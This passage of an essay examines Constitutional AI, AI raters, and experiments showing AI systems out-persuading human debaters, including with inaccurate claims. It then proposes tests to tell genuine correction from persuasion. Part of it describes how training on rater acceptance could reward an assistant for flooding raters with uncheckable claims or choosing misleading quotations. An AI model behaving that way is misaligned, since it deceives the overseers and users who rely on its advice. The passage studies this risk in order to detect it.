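Developers can also ask people for fewer judgements about particular outputs. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution, and AI systems apply it. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. A critic model then compares pairs of answers and records which one fits the principles better, and these AI labels replace human ones in further training.

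One sentence in a constitution can replace thousands of labels, and outsiders can read a published constitution and object to it. But the critic has to interpret the principles, and its interpretation may be biased. When 60 per cent of human raters favour agreeable comments, the labels at least record that 40 per cent did not, whereas a single critic with a slight preference for agreeable comments might choose them every time.

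Brophy argues that this kind of training resembles wide reflective equilibrium. He compares pretraining text to our unfiltered moral reactions, human preference labels to our considered judgements, the trained model's habits to moral principles, and the constitution to background theories. Testers look for prompts that make the model behave badly, and developers use the results to retrain it, much as a person revises her views after meeting a difficult case.

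But Brophy also lists constitutional principles among the moral principles, and it matters whether they are moral principles or background theories, because Daniels required background theories to have independent support. The physics of dice has that support, but a constitution that developers wrote to produce answers they already approved of does not. Brophy reports that Anthropic derived its principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose support outside the company comes from other people's moral judgements. He concedes that for a language model the constitution is a set of instructions, not an independently tested theory.

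The comparison is weakest on revision. When Ruth thought of the injured cyclist, she kept her judgement and changed her rule about promises. A model in training cannot do this, because if its answer conflicts with a principle, training changes the answer. Brophy acknowledges that the principles may be fixed, and that the designers do the real reflecting.

Whether the whole process resembles reflective equilibrium therefore depends on why the designers change the constitution. If they rewrite a principle because testers found a case in which following it was clearly wrong, that is much like what Ruth did. But they might also rewrite it after a lawsuit or an embarrassing headline. Brophy notes that companies sometimes care more about avoiding scandals than about whether their moral views are right. A reader who sees only the old and new versions may not be able to tell why the designers changed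 it.

Brophy suggests that developers could score how well a model's judgements, its principles and the relevant background theories agree, and review the constitution whenever conflicts persist. This would make a bad principle easier to change only if it conflicted with something. A constitution that included the gambler's fallacy would score well if the model applied it consistently and the background theories left out probability theory. Stich and Nisbett's objection to Goodman would apply to that constitution too.

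AI raters do not remove the need for human labels. In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected that even a developer who trained models entirely with AI raters might use human input to train those raters and human judgements to evaluate them, "as is the case today". If the people who supply these judgements share a bias, the AI raters may learn it, and evaluating the raters against the same people's judgements will not reveal it.

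### Could the same help talk people into errors?

Stich and Nisbett worried that a teacher might argue people into the gambler's fallacy about as easily as out of it, but they had tried this on only a few people. There is now much more evidence about how well an AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

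In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who first opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

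The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one. But they are evidence against the hope that people will notice when an assistant is misleading them.

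The experiments differ from rating because the AI systems had instructions to persuade, each person heard only one side, and people can disagree about a policy without anyone having made an error. A fact-checking assistant has no instructions to persuade, but if developers train it on how often raters accept its advice, training will favour whatever makes the advice convincing, including making more claims than anyone has time to check. Showing raters only the sources would not completely solve this, because an assistant can mislead people by choosing which quotations they see. Jain and colleagues found no such harm, but they had trained their assistant to look for reputable evidence.

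### How to tell correction from persuasion

Suppose half of the raters who begin with a wrong answer switch to the right one after talking to an assistant. To check whether the assistant improves their judgement, a developer can have it argue for the wrong answer to raters who began with the right one. If only 5 per cent of them switch, raters are much more likely to accept the assistant's conclusion when it is true. If 45 per cent switch, the assistant is almost as persuasive when it argues for a wrong answer, and it corrected the first group only because the developer had it argue for the right one.

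The experiment with Savage's and Allais's arguments worked in much the same way. Both arguments persuaded many people, though experts disagree about which side was right.

A developer can run a version of this test even when nobody knows the right answer. She could split raters into two halves at random, have the assistant argue to one that Ruth must repay her cousin and to the other that she need not, and compare their verdicts. If 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second say Ruth must repay, at least 30 people in 100 would give a different verdict if the assistant had taken the other side. The same test would show how far the program in Blair and colleagues' study shaped people's ideas of respect, if half of the participants saw a suggestion about litter and the other half saw a suggestion that litter doesn't matter.

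Raters who hear both sides might still favour whichever argument comes first or last, so the developer should also randomise the order. Both arguments should be about the same length and make about the same number of claims, given how much quantity seems to matter. If the verdicts depend on the order, the raters haven't settled the question. Verdicts that stay the same could mean that the raters weighed the arguments carefully or that they ignored them, as Jain and colleagues' raters perhaps did. The developer can find out which by including a group that hears no arguments.

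A developer can also ask people again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. In this group, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. A developer who had recorded people's views straight after the conversation would have captured shifts in opinion that mostly faded.

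A correction can fade because people forget good arguments, and a false claim can stay in someone's memory for years. Giving people a new problem without the assistant is therefore more informative than checking whether their change of mind lasts. Someone who has understood why ten heads in a row don't make tails more likely should be able to say whether a run of red makes black more likely at roulette, but someone who has only accepted the assistant's conclusion about coins may not. For a moral judgement, the new problem could be a case where the same reason counts against the person's own interests. If Ruth decides that small debts to rich people don't matter, we could ask her whether a poorer friend who owes her forty pounds may keep quiet about it.

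Finally, the developer can tell raters which of the assistant's claims were false. Raters who go back to their first answer were relying on those claims. Those who don't may have other reasons, or the false claims may still be influencing them, as happened with the people who still believed they were good at spotting fake suicide notes after learning that their scores had nothing to do with how well they had done.

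A judgement can pass all these tests and still be wrong, because two sides that disagree about one thing may share a more important mistake. In 1800, two advocates could have debated how harshly a slaveholder may punish the people he owns. A judge might have reached the same verdict whichever advocate spoke first, and stood by it ten months later, without asking whether anyone may own people at all.
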